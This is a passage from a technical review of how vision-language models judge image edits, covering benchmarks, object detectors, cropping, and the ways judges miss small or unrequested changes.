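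The strongest models did well on the changes that resemble common edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on local colour changes and 94.5% on replacements and changes of size. They did worse on objects that appear or disappear, where the best score was 79.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 61.7% there, about the same as the 61.2% reached by a baseline that used only the capitalisation and punctuation of the answer options, without the images. Many of the pairs come from surveillance footage and spot-the-difference puzzles, with changes as small as one missing bird, so removing a sofa from a photo should be much easier to notice.

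Multiple choice is also easier than writing a caption, because the right answer is among the options. Since the two images in every pair differ, the benchmark can't measure how often a model reports a change when the editor made none.

*DiffCap-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks for free-form difference captions, which is closer to what Yosef and colleagues did, and uses a VLM to score them. Wan and colleagues chose multiple choice because a scoring model may have biases of its own. The same objection applies to the 2025 study's use of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

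*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The images in each of its 2,000 test pairs differ by one local change to an object, attribute, count or position. The model has to describe the change and draw a box around the affected region in both images. Even the strongest closed models struggled, and most could not produce accurate descriptions and boxes together. This is weaker evidence about descriptions alone, because a model can describe the change correctly and still draw the box in the wrong place.

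Mu and colleagues improved results by fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model to work in a fixed order. It names the changed object, picks a position on a coarse grid, writes the description, and then gives exact coordinates. The description therefore depends on a location the model has already chosen. The model beat much larger general-purpose models on this task.

Current models would probably name the main change in far more than 39% of Yosef and colleagues' edits. Whether they could also list most of the six differences is much less certain, because a model can choose one true difference from four options without finding the other differences.

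### When two descriptions of the same image disagree

A caption of the whole image usually covers the setting and the main objects, and may leave out a small cup on a table that a caption of a crop around the cup will mention. The two captions are compatible in that case, but they can also contradict each other. The crop may cut off the handle, so that the model labels the cup a bowl, or the model may give the cup different colours in the full image and the crop. A judge that collects both general and object-level descriptions needs a rule for deciding which to trust.

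Yosef and colleagues built a pipeline that has such a rule. It works in four steps:

1. A program draws a box around the mask and cuts two crops from each image. One is tight. The other is padded, with the box doubled in size or enlarged to at least 15% of the image's dimensions.
2. Gemini describes the tight crop, the padded crop and the full image, for both the source and the edited image.
3. For each image, the program looks for the description that shares the most nouns with the instruction, counting synonyms. If none of them shares any, it takes one that mentions the same objects as at least one other description.
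4. GPT-4 receives the instruction and the two chosen descriptions. It writes the difference caption and names the type of edit and the objects involved.

The pipeline uses only the full images if there are several boxes or the cropping fails. Its captions identified the main change correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

This apparently large improvement comes from an uneven comparison, in which GPT-4o had only the two images while the pipeline also had the instruction and the mask. The annotators found that about 85% of the edits reflected the instruction. A program that ignored the images and rewrote "Let the floor be made of wood" as "The floor was changed to wood" should therefore name the main change about 85% of the time, more often than the pipeline does. The annotators also wrote the reference captions by correcting the pipeline's captions, which may favour the pipeline.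 By majority vote, they rated only 60% of its original captions accurate, perhaps because a caption can name the right change and still get a detail wrong.

The rule for choosing among descriptions is also biased toward those that mention the object in the instruction. If the instruction was to add a dog and Gemini wrongly mentions a dog in one of its three descriptions of the edited image, the program will tend to choose that description, which makes the failed edit look successful. If the instruction was to remove a dog, one mistaken mention makes a successful edit look like a failure.

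The pipeline also starts over with different crops if GPT-4 returns an invalid type of edit, such as "None". This makes sense for captioning a dataset in which most edits worked, but a judge must be able to answer "None" because editing models often return the source image unchanged.

Yosef and colleagues also tried asking questions about specific objects and asking for long descriptions of the images. Both often led to significant hallucinations and to incorrect or biased descriptions, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4 or LLaVA 1.5 did not solve this. They observed this while building the pipeline, not in a controlled comparison, but there is a plausible explanation. A question such as "What colour is the dog's collar?" implies that there is a dog with a collar, and a model may name a colour even if there is no collar. Long descriptions give the model more chances to be wrong.

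This is a problem for the most natural version of the method, in which the model describes the whole image, then each object that matters, and then gives a verdict. The pipeline comes closest to testing this procedure, but it ends with a caption instead of a verdict. The 75% is also an average over successful and failed edits, so it doesn't show how many failures a judge using these captions would catch. A more cautious judge could treat a contradiction between two descriptions as a reason to look again or withhold a verdict, instead of picking the description that best fits the instruction.

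### Keeping the instruction out of the description

A model that has read the instruction may describe the requested change even if the image doesn't show it. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) tries to prevent this with a warning in one of its prompts. The model receives an edited image, a caption and the edit request, and has to add any missing details to the caption. The warning, written partly in capitals, is not to add anything from the request that isn't in the image.

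*WiseEdit* (2025), a benchmark for edits that require knowledge or creativity, prompts the judge to note the differences it observes, then work out from the instruction what the edited image should look like, and then compare the two before giving a score from 1 to 10. In one example from the prompt, the instruction is to raise both hands of the person on the left, and the judge should lower the score if the editor raises only one hand, or the hand of the person on the right. This order encourages the model to examine the images before scoring the edit, but the instruction is part of the same request, so it can still influence which differences the model reports.

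Withholding the instruction is safer. *Instruct-CLIP* (Chen, Sra and Sen, 2025) does this to repair training data for image editors. The paper reports many examples in a widely used dataset where the instruction didn't match the change between the images. Its network learns to place the visual change between two images close to the matching instruction in a shared vector space. A decoder then turns the visual change into a new instruction without using the old one. This method produced more than 120,000 corrected examples. But the network learned from the same flawed dataset, and the decoder works from a weighted average of the vectors of existing instructions, so it may describe an unusual failure as a familiar edit.

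In *What Changed?*, Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to judging. Their system, DICE, has two stages, both built on the open VLM Idefics3-8B. The first stage receives the two images without the instruction and lists the differences, each with a type (add, edit or remove), a short description of the object and box coordinates. The second stage receives the instruction, decides whether each difference belongs to the requested edit, and gives a reason.

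The researchers trained the first stage on 118,000 pairs of similar real photos, where the task was to name objects that appear in only one of the two. They then trained it on 97,000 pairs in which a program had filled in or replaced parts of a photo. They left out the outputs of instruction-based editors so that the model wouldn't learn particular editors' quirks. The second stage needed only 116 annotated edits.

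On 800 hand-annotated edits, the second stage judged 85.4% of the differences correctly when given the human-drawn boxes. This is raw accuracy, so it depends partly on how many of the differences were relevant. As in Yosef and colleagues' study, the main weakness was in noticing what had changed. The usual measure of this is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right regions without false alarms. The first stage scored 40.1 when a box counted as correct if its overlap with the human box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. Averaged over stricter overlap requirements, it scored 22.3, or 15.5 if the type of change also had to be right.

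DICE still ranked five editors in the same order as people did. Ten annotators rated 200 edits from each editor, and DICE counted an edit as correct if it found at least one relevant difference.

| Editor | Correct edits (DICE) | Instruction following (people, 1–5) | No change (DICE) | No change (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 11.0% | 2.0 | 54.5% | 40.5% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 15.5% | 2.3 | 44.0% | 22.0% |
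| MGIE | 23.0% | 2.7 | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| MagicBrush | 24.5% | 2.9 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| InstructDiffusion | 30.0% | 3.0 | 13.5% | 10.5% |

DICE reported unchanged images more often than people did for every editor, and twice as often for InstructPix2Pix. Part of the gap may arise because the study counted an image as unchanged in the human ratings only if it had the top rating for preservation and the bottom rating for following the instruction. But the gap is also consistent with DICE missing changes. The paper reports that DICE's and people's rankings of the editors for unwanted changes also agree, although DICE placed MGIE slightly ahead of MagicBrush and people placed them the other way round.

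The second stage adds useful information. When the researchers hid the relevant changes in both images and measured the CLIP similarity of the rest, its correlation with human ratings of preservation rose from 0.51 to 0.55. Hiding every detected difference instead lowered it to 0.33. The gain is small, but the contrast suggests that DICE can often tell requested changes from unrequested ones once it has found them.

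In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of describing the image first. They work on an app that suggests further edits, and they needed to catch suggestions that make no sense for the current image. A suggestion fails if it relies on something that isn't in the image, such as "remove the hat" when nobody is wearing one, or asks for something that is already true, such as "make the hat red" when the hat is red.

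Their verifier first records the objects, people, text and regions in the image. It then splits each suggestion into a source, which must already be in the image, and a target, which must not yet be true. In "Add a hat", the hat is the target, so the image doesn't need to contain one. To count a source as present, the verifier must describe its location and appearance. For the target, it writes the desired state next to the current one.

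The researchers compared this with the same rubric in a single pass, on 488 faulty suggestions and 491 excellent ones:

| | Single pass | Image first, source and target separate |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions caught | 47.5% | 78.7% |
| Missing sources caught | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Targets already true caught | 43.4% | 74.5% |
| Excellent suggestions rejected | 22.2% | 0.6% |

Balanced accuracy rises from about 63% to 89%. This is the clearest evidence that a written description can improve a visual check, but two things limit how far it applies to edit judges. The verifier looks at one image and a proposed edit, so it never has to compare a source image with an edited one. The experiment also introduced the description and the separation of source and target together, so the separation could account for much of the gain, especially the drop in false rejections. A single-pass judge may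 reject "add a hat" because it can't see a hat, and separating source from target prevents that mistake whether or not the description comes first.

It is also unclear whether the verifier describes the scene before it sees the suggestions. Zhang and colleagues write that it does, but also that one call to the model scores all the suggestions together. If the suggestions are already in the prompt when the model describes the scene, they could affect the description even though the model writes it first. Using one call to describe the scene without the suggestions and another to score them would rule this out.

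The split would be easy to adapt to finished edits. For "make the hat red", the source image should contain a hat that isn't red, and the edited image should contain the same hat in red. Each check then tests a specific statement about one image, though deciding whether it is the same hat still requires comparing the two images.

### Verdicts that contradict the description

Even when the description is right, the verdict may not follow from it. Alimohammadi, Izadpanah and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, ran into this with a judge that has to describe, label and score each edit. Their editor takes a pair of before-and-after pictures as an example and copies selected changes to a new image. The judge first describes the output. For each selected change, it then describes what happened in the example and what happened in the output, and chooses one of three labels. The label determines whether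 the edit counts as detected and which scores are allowed:

| Label | Detected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The output reproduces the same change | Yes | 9–10 |
| The same aspect changed, but in a different way | Yes | 5–7 |
| That aspect did not change | No | 1 |

The judge occasionally broke these rules, for example by giving a high score to an edit it had marked as undetected. To correct for this, Alimohammadi and colleagues cap the score for the selected edits at 2 if the judge detected none of them and at 5 if it detected fewer than half. The paper doesn't report how often the judge broke the rules.

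The correction assumes that the detection mark is right and the score is wrong, which may not be true. It also only lowers scores, and never raises one that is too low for an edit the judge did detect. Because the label almost fully determines the score, a program could assign the score from the label, which would prevent this kind of contradiction. Zhang and colleagues do something similar by computing the final result from the verifier's structured answers and ignoring its free-form explanation.

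The filter in *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* leaves more room for contradictions because its output format puts the decision to accept and an overall score before the four answers about captions and images. The answers come too late to influence the verdict, as when a model gives a score before its justification. Computing the verdict from the four answers would also avoid this problem.

None of these fixes helps if the description itself is wrong. Alimohammadi and colleagues gave the same outputs and prompt to three judges. For an older editing method called Edit Transfer, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 each detected 18% of the requested changes, while Gemma 3 detected 62%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because Edit Transfer also scored far below the other methods on two CLIP measures of whether an output changed in the intended direction. Alimohammadi and colleagues also note that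 it often makes only weak changes or leaves the image almost unchanged. Gemma 3 gave higher scores as well, averaging 5.8 out of 10 against 2.3 and 2.4 for the other two judges, so its scores agreed with its detections. A check for contradictions would therefore find little wrong with a judge that consistently reports changes that aren't there.

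## Keeping track of objects between the two images

To judge some edits, a model has to match objects in the edited image to objects in the source. Suppose the source image shows two white cups on a table, the instruction is "remove the left cup", and the edited image shows one cup. The edit succeeded if the remaining cup is the one that stood on the right. Because the cups look alike, the judge can only tell from the cup's position relative to things that didn't move, such as a plate. For "move the lamp to the right of the sofa", the judge has to check that the lamp is gone from its original place as well as that there is one to the right of the sofa, because the editor may have added a second lamp and left the first where it was.

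A VLM comparing the two images may report a removed object as still present, or attribute the edit to the wrong one of several similar objects. It may also confuse the source with the edited image and describe a removal as an addition, though such swaps explained only a small part of the errors in Yosef and colleagues' captioning test. Miscounting is another risk, and it matters because an instruction that specifies a number requires an exact count. *DLEBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits to small objects, tells the judge in its prompt that the target may appear several times and that any count other than the requested one is a wrong action.

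VLMs sometimes fail even on simple questions about one image. *What Stays in the Picture?* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) describes two such failures in CRIE-Agent, a system that adds several objects to a picture and then has Qwen3-VL-8B answer yes/no questions about the result. In one, the model answered that no dog was clearly visible, although one was. In the other, it answered that a dog was not to the left of a flower, although it was.

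Both mistakes made CRIE-Agent redo the whole edit from the source image, up to a limit of three attempts. It then keeps the attempt with the fewest missing or extra objects and uses other errors only to break ties, so overlooking one dog can make it reject the best attempt. The paper gives no error rate for the verifier. Checking and retrying still raised the share of fully correct edits from 11.0% to 21.5% with one editor. But the judge for those figures was a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as the verifier, and may make some of the same mistakes. For the complete system with that editor, this judge rated 39.5% of edits fully correct, while GLM-4.6V-Flash, a judge from another family, rated 54.5% fully correct on the same images.

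This scoring is strict because every check must pass, as with the four caption checks described earlier. One of the printed requests specifies five objects, five colours and four left-or-right relations, for a total of 14 checks. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of satisfied checks and its errors are independent, it would fail about 35% of perfect edits.

### Listing the objects first

EdiVal-Agent, Chen and colleagues' evaluation system, uses an object detector for much of this work. An object detector is a model that finds named objects in an image and draws a box around each. GPT-4o first lists the clearly visible objects in the source image under names such as "metal yellow sign", and records each one's colour, material, text, number and whether it is in the foreground. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any phrase, then looks for each listed object. The program drops objects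 that the detector doesn't find with enough confidence. It also drops those whose boxes cover more than 40% of the image or span nearly its full width or height, since these are often spurious.

VLMs list objects that aren't in the picture, so Ye, He and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter in *Edit-R2* to build a benchmark of 720 editing sessions. They keep an object only if Grounding DINO finds at least one sufficiently confident box for it, and they discard boxes that cover more than 90% of the image. The filter fails when the detector makes the same mistake as the VLM, and it can't restore an object the VLM left out.

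EdiVal-Agent tests three edits in a row, each applied to the result of the last, and keeps three lists of objects as it goes. An invented session shows how they change:

| After this step | All objects so far | Originals not yet edited | Available for the next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cup, lamp, laptop | cup, lamp, laptop | cup, lamp, laptop |
| "Remove the cup" | cup, lamp, laptop | lamp, laptop | lamp, laptop |
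| "Change the colour of the lamp to red" | cup, lamp, laptop | laptop | red lamp, laptop |
| "Add a book on the left of the laptop" | cup, lamp, laptop, book | laptop | red lamp, laptop, book |

The list of available objects prevents the program from generating an instruction to recolour a cup that should be gone. The program uses the list of unedited originals to identify objects that should still look the same, and compares their image features before and after editing. It uses the list of all objects to mask out every object that has ever been in the scene, and then compares only the backgrounds.

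These lists change according to the instructions, whether or not the editor carries them out. If the editor ignores "Remove the cup", the cup still disappears from the list of available objects. Relying on the lists to judge what is in the picture would therefore mean assuming that every earlier edit had worked. EdiVal-Agent avoids this by running the detector on the images before and after each edit.

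It counts a session as successful only if every edit in it passes. If each verdict were right 81% of the time and the errors were independent, all three verdicts would be right in about 53% of sessions.

Ye and colleagues also use sessions that require the judge to refer back to earlier images. They too keep an updated object list, and then have a language model replace some names with pronouns. For example, after "Remove the green chair in the corner", the next instruction is "Add a lamp there". The chair is gone by then, so the judge has to look at an earlier image to find where "there" is. A VLM receives the whole sequence, checks the edits in order, and gives the session a zero at the first failure.

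In a test on 400 edits, Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-235B agreed with people 81.5% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B 68.3%. The gap was widest in sessions with a standing rule, such as making every added object red. In those sessions, the smaller model systematically accepted edits that people rejected.

### Turning boxes into verdicts

For edits that add, remove, replace, move or count objects, EdiVal-Agent applies fixed rules to the detector's boxes:

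| Edit | The edit passes if |
|---|---|
| Add | The detector finds the new object in the edited image but not in the source, and on the correct side of the reference object if the instruction names one |
| Remove | The detector finds the object in the source but not in the edited image |
| Replace | The detector finds the old object in the source and the new one in the edited image, and their boxes overlap |
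| Move | The detector finds both the moved object and the reference object in the edited image, finds no more copies of the moved object than before, and the moved object is on the correct side |
| Change the count | The number of boxes in the edited image equals the requested number |

For replacements, a VLM first rejects obvious failures. For positions, the program takes the most confident box for each object and compares their centres. The rule for "left of" is

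$$x_{\text{target}} < x_{\text{reference}} - \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin.

Suppose the instruction is to move a cup to the left of a laptop. Horizontal positions run from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. In the edited image, the laptop's box runs from 0.35 to 0.60, so its centre is at 0.475 and the cup's centre must be below $0.475 - 0.05 = 0.425$. If the cup's box runs from 0.18 to 0.28, its centre is at 0.23 and the edit passes. If the cup's box runs from 0.40 to 0.50, its centre is at 0.45 and the edit fails.

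A cup spanning 0.35 to 0.45 also passes because its centre is at 0.40, even though it is entirely within the laptop's horizontal range. Many people would say this cup is in front of the laptop, so the rule, though precise, doesn't always match what people mean by "left of".

The limit on copies catches an editor that adds a second cup and leaves the first in place. But the rule doesn't check that the cup on the left is the original, so an editor could delete the original, draw a different cup on the left, and still pass. The rule also doesn't check where the cup was in the source image. If it was already to the left of the laptop, an editor that returns the image unchanged will pass.

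The rules for adding and removing objects have a similar gap, because they identify objects by name. After a correct "remove the left cup" edit, the detector would still find the other cup, so the edit would fail. An edit that adds a second cup would always fail, because the detector finds a cup in the source image. The benchmark largely avoids these cases by naming objects by colour and material, as in "wooden brown door", and by not asking for one of several identical objects. EdiVal-Agent's results therefore don't show how well its rules would handle such requests, which users do make.

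The detector can't check changes to colour, material, text or background, so a VLM judges them. For colour and material, the program crops the image around the detected object, enlarges the crop if its bounding box is very small, and asks the VLM a yes/no question, such as whether the pen is made of metal. For new text on an object, the VLM reads the text in the crop, and the program compares it with the requested text, ignoring capitalisation, punctuation and spacing. For backgrounds, the VLM answers a question about the whole image.

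### Agreement with people

Chen and colleagues collected 4,576 human annotations of edits. The raters saw the source image, the edited image and the instruction, and judged whether the edit had followed the instruction. EdiVal-Agent agreed with the raters 81.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% for Qwen2.5-VL on its own and 65.4% for a method based on CLIP's directional similarity. The raters agreed with one another 85.5% of the time.

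The results by type of edit are more informative than the averages. These are the values of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance:

| Type of edit | Qwen2.5-VL alone | EdiVal-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Move | −0.04 | 0.33 |
| Change the count | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Text | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Add | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Background | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Replace | 0.60 | 0.54 |
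| Colour | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Material | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| All edits | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The detector helps most with removals, moves and counts. On moves, the VLM alone did no better than chance, and Chen and colleagues suspect poor spatial reasoning. On removals, they suspect that it tends to report objects that are no longer in the image. Even with the detector, agreement on moves and counts is modest.

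On colour, material, background and replacement, the VLM did better without the detector. The gap is large for material, and cropping may be the cause. If the program searches for a "plastic black pen" after the editor has turned the pen to metal, the detector may miss the pen or box something else. A crop also removes surroundings that could help the VLM recognise a material. The paper doesn't test either explanation, but the table suggests using the detector for removals, moves and counts and letting the VLM judge the other changes from the full images.

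EdiVal-Agent's overall advantage is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Its agreement rate over all edits is six points higher than Qwen2.5-VL's, but the two methods have almost the same kappa. Qwen2.5-VL's reported kappa is 0.62, which for yes/no verdicts requires the judge and the raters to agree on at least 80% of the edits. Its reported agreement is only 75.2%, so the two figures can't describe the same set of verdicts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. EdiVal-Agent's advantage on removals, moves and counts is large enough that it probably holds despite this discrepancy, but its overall gain could be close to zero.

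### When the detector is wrong

According to Chen and colleagues, EdiVal-Agent's most severe errors occur when its detector, Grounding DINO, finds objects that aren't there. In their example, the editor correctly followed an instruction to replace a stone gray railing with a wooden fence. Grounding DINO detected both a railing and a fence in the same part of the edited image, with high confidence in each, so the program counted the railing as still present and marked the edit as a failure.

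That explanation works only if the old object must be absent from the edited image. The detailed procedure in the same paper, summarised in the table of rules above, doesn't check for this, so a falsely detected railing couldn't cause a failure. Requiring the old object to be absent means a false detection can fail a good edit, but without that requirement an editor can leave the railing in place, draw a fence in front of it and still pass, unless the VLM's first check catches it.

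Similar mistakes affect the other rules differently. A false detection makes a successful removal look like a failure, but it can make a failed addition look like a success. A missed object can make a failed removal look like a success, and it makes a successful addition look like a failure. For counts, one extra or missing box is enough to change the verdict, and the number of boxes depends on the confidence threshold. If the detector finds three bears with high confidence and mistakes a shadow for a fourth with a confidence of 0.34, a threshold of 0.30 gives four bears and a threshold of 0.35 gives three.

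*ABACUS* (2026), a benchmark for edits that change the number of objects, takes its source-image counts from an existing dataset in which annotations outline every object, and requires two detectors to confirm them. A VLM proposes plausible instructions and ranges, but it never sets a count or scores an edit. These precautions make the source count reliable, but counting objects in the edited image remains a problem because that image has no annotations and the editor may have produced half-formed or merged objects.

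### Looking at the place where an object was

A detector searches for an object by name, but a person checking whether the left cup is gone would look at the spot where it stood. Xie, Li and Meng (2026), in *Is It Still There?*, built a system called STILL around this idea. It looks for changes between two videos of the same scene, such as a room or shop, filmed at different times and from different positions. STILL doesn't judge image edits, but it has to match objects between the two videos, which is harder than matching them between an image and its edited version.

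The researchers first gave VLMs five frames from each of two videos and asked them to list the objects that someone had added, removed or moved. The models reported changes in most cases even when both sets of frames came from a single video in which nothing had changed. Training Qwen3.5-9B on 40 pairs of videos helped, but the model still found only 36% of removed objects and 34% of moved ones, compared with 57% of added ones. An added object is visible in the later video, but to confirm a removal the model has to find the right empty patch of table.

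STILL divides the task into three steps:

1. An existing change detector, SceneDiff, proposes objects that may have changed.
2. A 3D reconstruction of both videos shows where each object's original position appears in the other video. This works even if the object is gone, because the reconstruction relies on walls, furniture and other fixed parts of the scene.
3. A VLM sees a crop of the object beside a crop of that place, and answers whether the object is still there. It answers the same question from the wider set of frames, where it can also say that the place isn't visible.

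| Method | Removed objects found | Moved objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 trained to list changes | 36% | 34% |
| SceneDiff without a VLM | 52% | 59% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5 asked about the place | 62% | 65% |
| STILL, with Qwen3.5 trained on such questions | 62% | 58% |

Training didn't increase the share of changes the system found, but it raised the share of its reported changes that were real from 34% to about 62%. The researchers compared the untrained model with SceneDiff at the same precision, so SceneDiff's figure was also 34%.

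Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs mainly lack information about where the object was. The results support this, but part of the improvement comes from SceneDiff. SceneDiff alone already found many more removed and moved objects than the VLM trained to list changes. Asking the untrained VLM about each place added 10 percentage points for removed objects and 6 for moved ones. SceneDiff also accounts for part of the reduction in false alarms. On frames from the two halves of an unchanged video, untrained Qwen3.5 reported changes in 93% of cases when asked for a list and in 12% when asked about specific places, while SceneDiff alone did so in about 8%.

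A further test separates the two contributions better. When the candidates came from Grounding DINO, which does not detect changes, the trained verifier had an average precision of 43.0, against 25.6 for SceneDiff and 19.4 for the VLM trained to list changes. Asking about a specific place therefore helps even when no change detector proposes the candidates.

The researchers also tried having a VLM find the place on its own. Across several versions, it found the places of 32–52% of unchanged objects but only 7–23% of changed ones. SIFT, a standard method for matching visual details between images, had a similar gap, finding 53% of unchanged objects and 26% of changed ones. Both approaches look for something that resembles the object, so they fail when the object is gone.

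Finding the same place in both images should be much easier when one is an edit of the other, because the camera usually hasn't moved. A judge could crop the same coordinates from both images, without any 3D reconstruction. Chen and colleagues already do this to measure content preservation, applying boxes from the source image to the edited one. They compare image features instead of pixels, because a slight shift in an object can greatly change the pixel values. An editor that redraws the whole image could move objects far enough to make the crops misleading.

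For "remove the left cup", the judge would check that there is no longer a cup at the left position and that there is still one at the right, so it would not have to tell two identical cups apart. This could still fail if the editor moved the remaining cup to the middle, or if similar objects stood close together. Several of STILL's errors were on shop shelves, where an identical product stood in the place of the one someone had taken. Xie and colleagues tested the method on scene changes in video, not on edits, so how much it would improve an edit judge has not been measured.

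## Changes too small for the judge to see

A judge that finds the right place in both images may still miss what changed there. *ReactBench* (2026), a collection of errors that VLMs make about images, includes a photo of a tennis match from which an editor had deleted a billboard. When asked what had changed behind the net, the model described a barrier wall and some seats and answered that nothing had changed.

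### Why a model can miss a local change

A VLM shrinks any image that exceeds its pixel budget, divides it into a grid of patches, and turns each patch into a vector called a visual token. In Qwen2.5-VL, one token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image becomes about 1,300 tokens, and an object filling 0.5% of the image gets about seven of them. If the model first shrinks the image to 512 × 512, the object gets fewer than two tokens to represent its colour, shape, texture and any text on it.

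*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,753 cases in which one of three small open VLMs answered a question wrongly from the whole image but correctly after also getting a close-up of the relevant region. A close-up can restore pixels that the model lost by shrinking the image, but it also spreads the region over more tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers cropped the region from the shrunken image and enlarged it, which adds tokens but no detail. Even when the model had received only a seventeenth of the original pixels, the enlarged crop fixed 47–73% of the failures, while enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%. In many cases, the shrunken image still contained the necessary detail, but on too few tokens for the model to use it.

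Training may be a second cause. Many image encoders learn from pictures paired with captions, which usually name the scene and its main objects. This training does little to make an encoder preserve details that captions leave out, and the rest of the model's training may include few comparisons of nearly identical pictures. The evidence for this hypothesis is still indirect.

Long, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a third cause in *SpatialReward*, that judges pay too little attention to the source image. In one example, a judge missed that a doctor's mask had disappeared. The edit looks fine without the source image, because nothing is odd about a doctor without a mask. Their evidence includes maps of the model's attention for individual examples, which illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

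### Detection rates on web pages

In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice small changes between screenshots of web pages, where the code determines exactly what differs. They changed one visual property of one element, such as letter spacing, and kept the pair of screenshots only if no pixels changed outside that element. The benchmark has 3,900 such pairs, covering 13 kinds of change at three levels of difficulty, and 500 identical pairs.

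The prompt said that a change may have been made and asked for every visible difference. A language model then checked whether the answer included the true change. These are the results for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Easy changes found | Medium | Hard | All | Reported a change between identical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
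| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 32.5% | 18.2% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 0% |

InternVL3.5 made no false reports because it reported almost nothing.

Detection rates depended heavily on the kind of change. The best model for each kind found 87% of changes to how items were spread across a row, 70% of changes to text and 58% of changes to opacity, but only 27% of changes to the direction of a colour gradient. The median model found 13% of changes to rounded corners and 4% of changes to line spacing.

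Larger changes were not easier to find. Across the 13 kinds of change, the average detection rate had almost no correlation with the share of pixels that changed (−0.08) or with the distance between the two images' CLIP features (0.06). These distances fell in a narrow range for every kind of change, which fits the idea that features learned from captions barely capture such details. But the changes that affected CLIP's features most were not the ones that models found most often, so weak features are probably not the whole explanation.

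The results for Qwen3-VL-235B also suggest that some misses happen after the image has been encoded. Its two versions encode images in the same way, but the one that reasons before answering found 19% of the changes and the one that answers directly found 5%. Reasoning made almost no difference to the 30-billion-parameter model.

Judging an edit is easier than DiffSpot's task in one respect, because the instruction describes the change to look for. DiffSpot is therefore more informative about unrequested changes. Its low detection rates are consistent with the results on Yosef and colleagues' edited photos, where the best models found one difference in eight. Some of DiffSpot's hard changes are tiny, such as moving letters apart by 6% of the font size, and the study doesn't report how many of them people would notice.

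### Small objects in photographs

*DLEBench* is closer to an edit judge's task. Its 1,889 instructions ask for changes to small objects in cluttered photos, such as recolouring one woman's scarf. According to the abstract, these objects take up 1–10% of the image, but by the paper's own measurements most take up less than 1%. The best of ten editors scored only 49 out of 100 for following the instructions, so a judge has many failures to catch.

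The judge first checks whether the editor changed the right object, then whether it made the right kind of change, and then whether it altered anything else about the object. Each edit gets the label for the first check it fails, or "Flawless Execution" if it passes all three. Four people labelled a sample of edits by the same rules and agreed closely with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

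The researchers compared three ways of judging with these human labels:

- Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-4.1 judges from the full images.
- Gemini-3-Pro can also call tools that locate objects, zoom in, show crops of the regions where pixels differ, and sharpen the crops.
- Gemini-3-Pro receives crops around the object, based on boxes that people drew, from the source image, the edited image and a correct reference image.

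The judge with human-drawn boxes agreed with people most closely, followed by the judge with tools and then the two judges that used only the full images. One instruction was to turn a blue dustpan red. The editor made it red but also turned it into a bulky scoop like a snow shovel. Both full-image judges rated the result flawless, while the other two detected the new shape, as people had.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of cropping, because the judge with human-drawn boxes also saw what a correct result looked like. The judge with tools needs neither boxes nor a reference image, but it has to find the object first. Grounding DINO often misses objects this small, so the model may have to search by zooming in repeatedly. Sharpening the crops could also create differences between two crops that were originally the same, because the tool fills in plausible detail.

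### Planted errors in captions and generated images

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced FOCUS, a benchmark of more than 4,000 outputs with known errors. It tests judges of written answers about images, such as captions, and judges of images generated from text. It doesn't test judges of edits, although the researchers used an image editor to plant errors in the generated images, such as a misspelled shop sign or a shadow pointing towards the light. Human reviewers then confirmed that the errors should lower the score.

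The table shows the share of errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B missed. When the judge scored one output at a time, an error counted as missed if the score was the same with and without it. In pairwise comparison, an error counted as missed if the judge didn't choose the original. When the judge had a reference, an error counted as missed if the judge gave the faulty output a perfect score.

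| Method | Written answers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain prompt | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Separate score for each quality | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Pairwise, separate verdict for each quality | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Score with a correct reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

The judges in FOCUS had more trouble noticing planted errors in images than in text, and seeing the original beside the faulty version helped a lot. An edit judge always has the source image, but it must also tell requested changes from unrequested ones, which the FOCUS judges didn't have to do.

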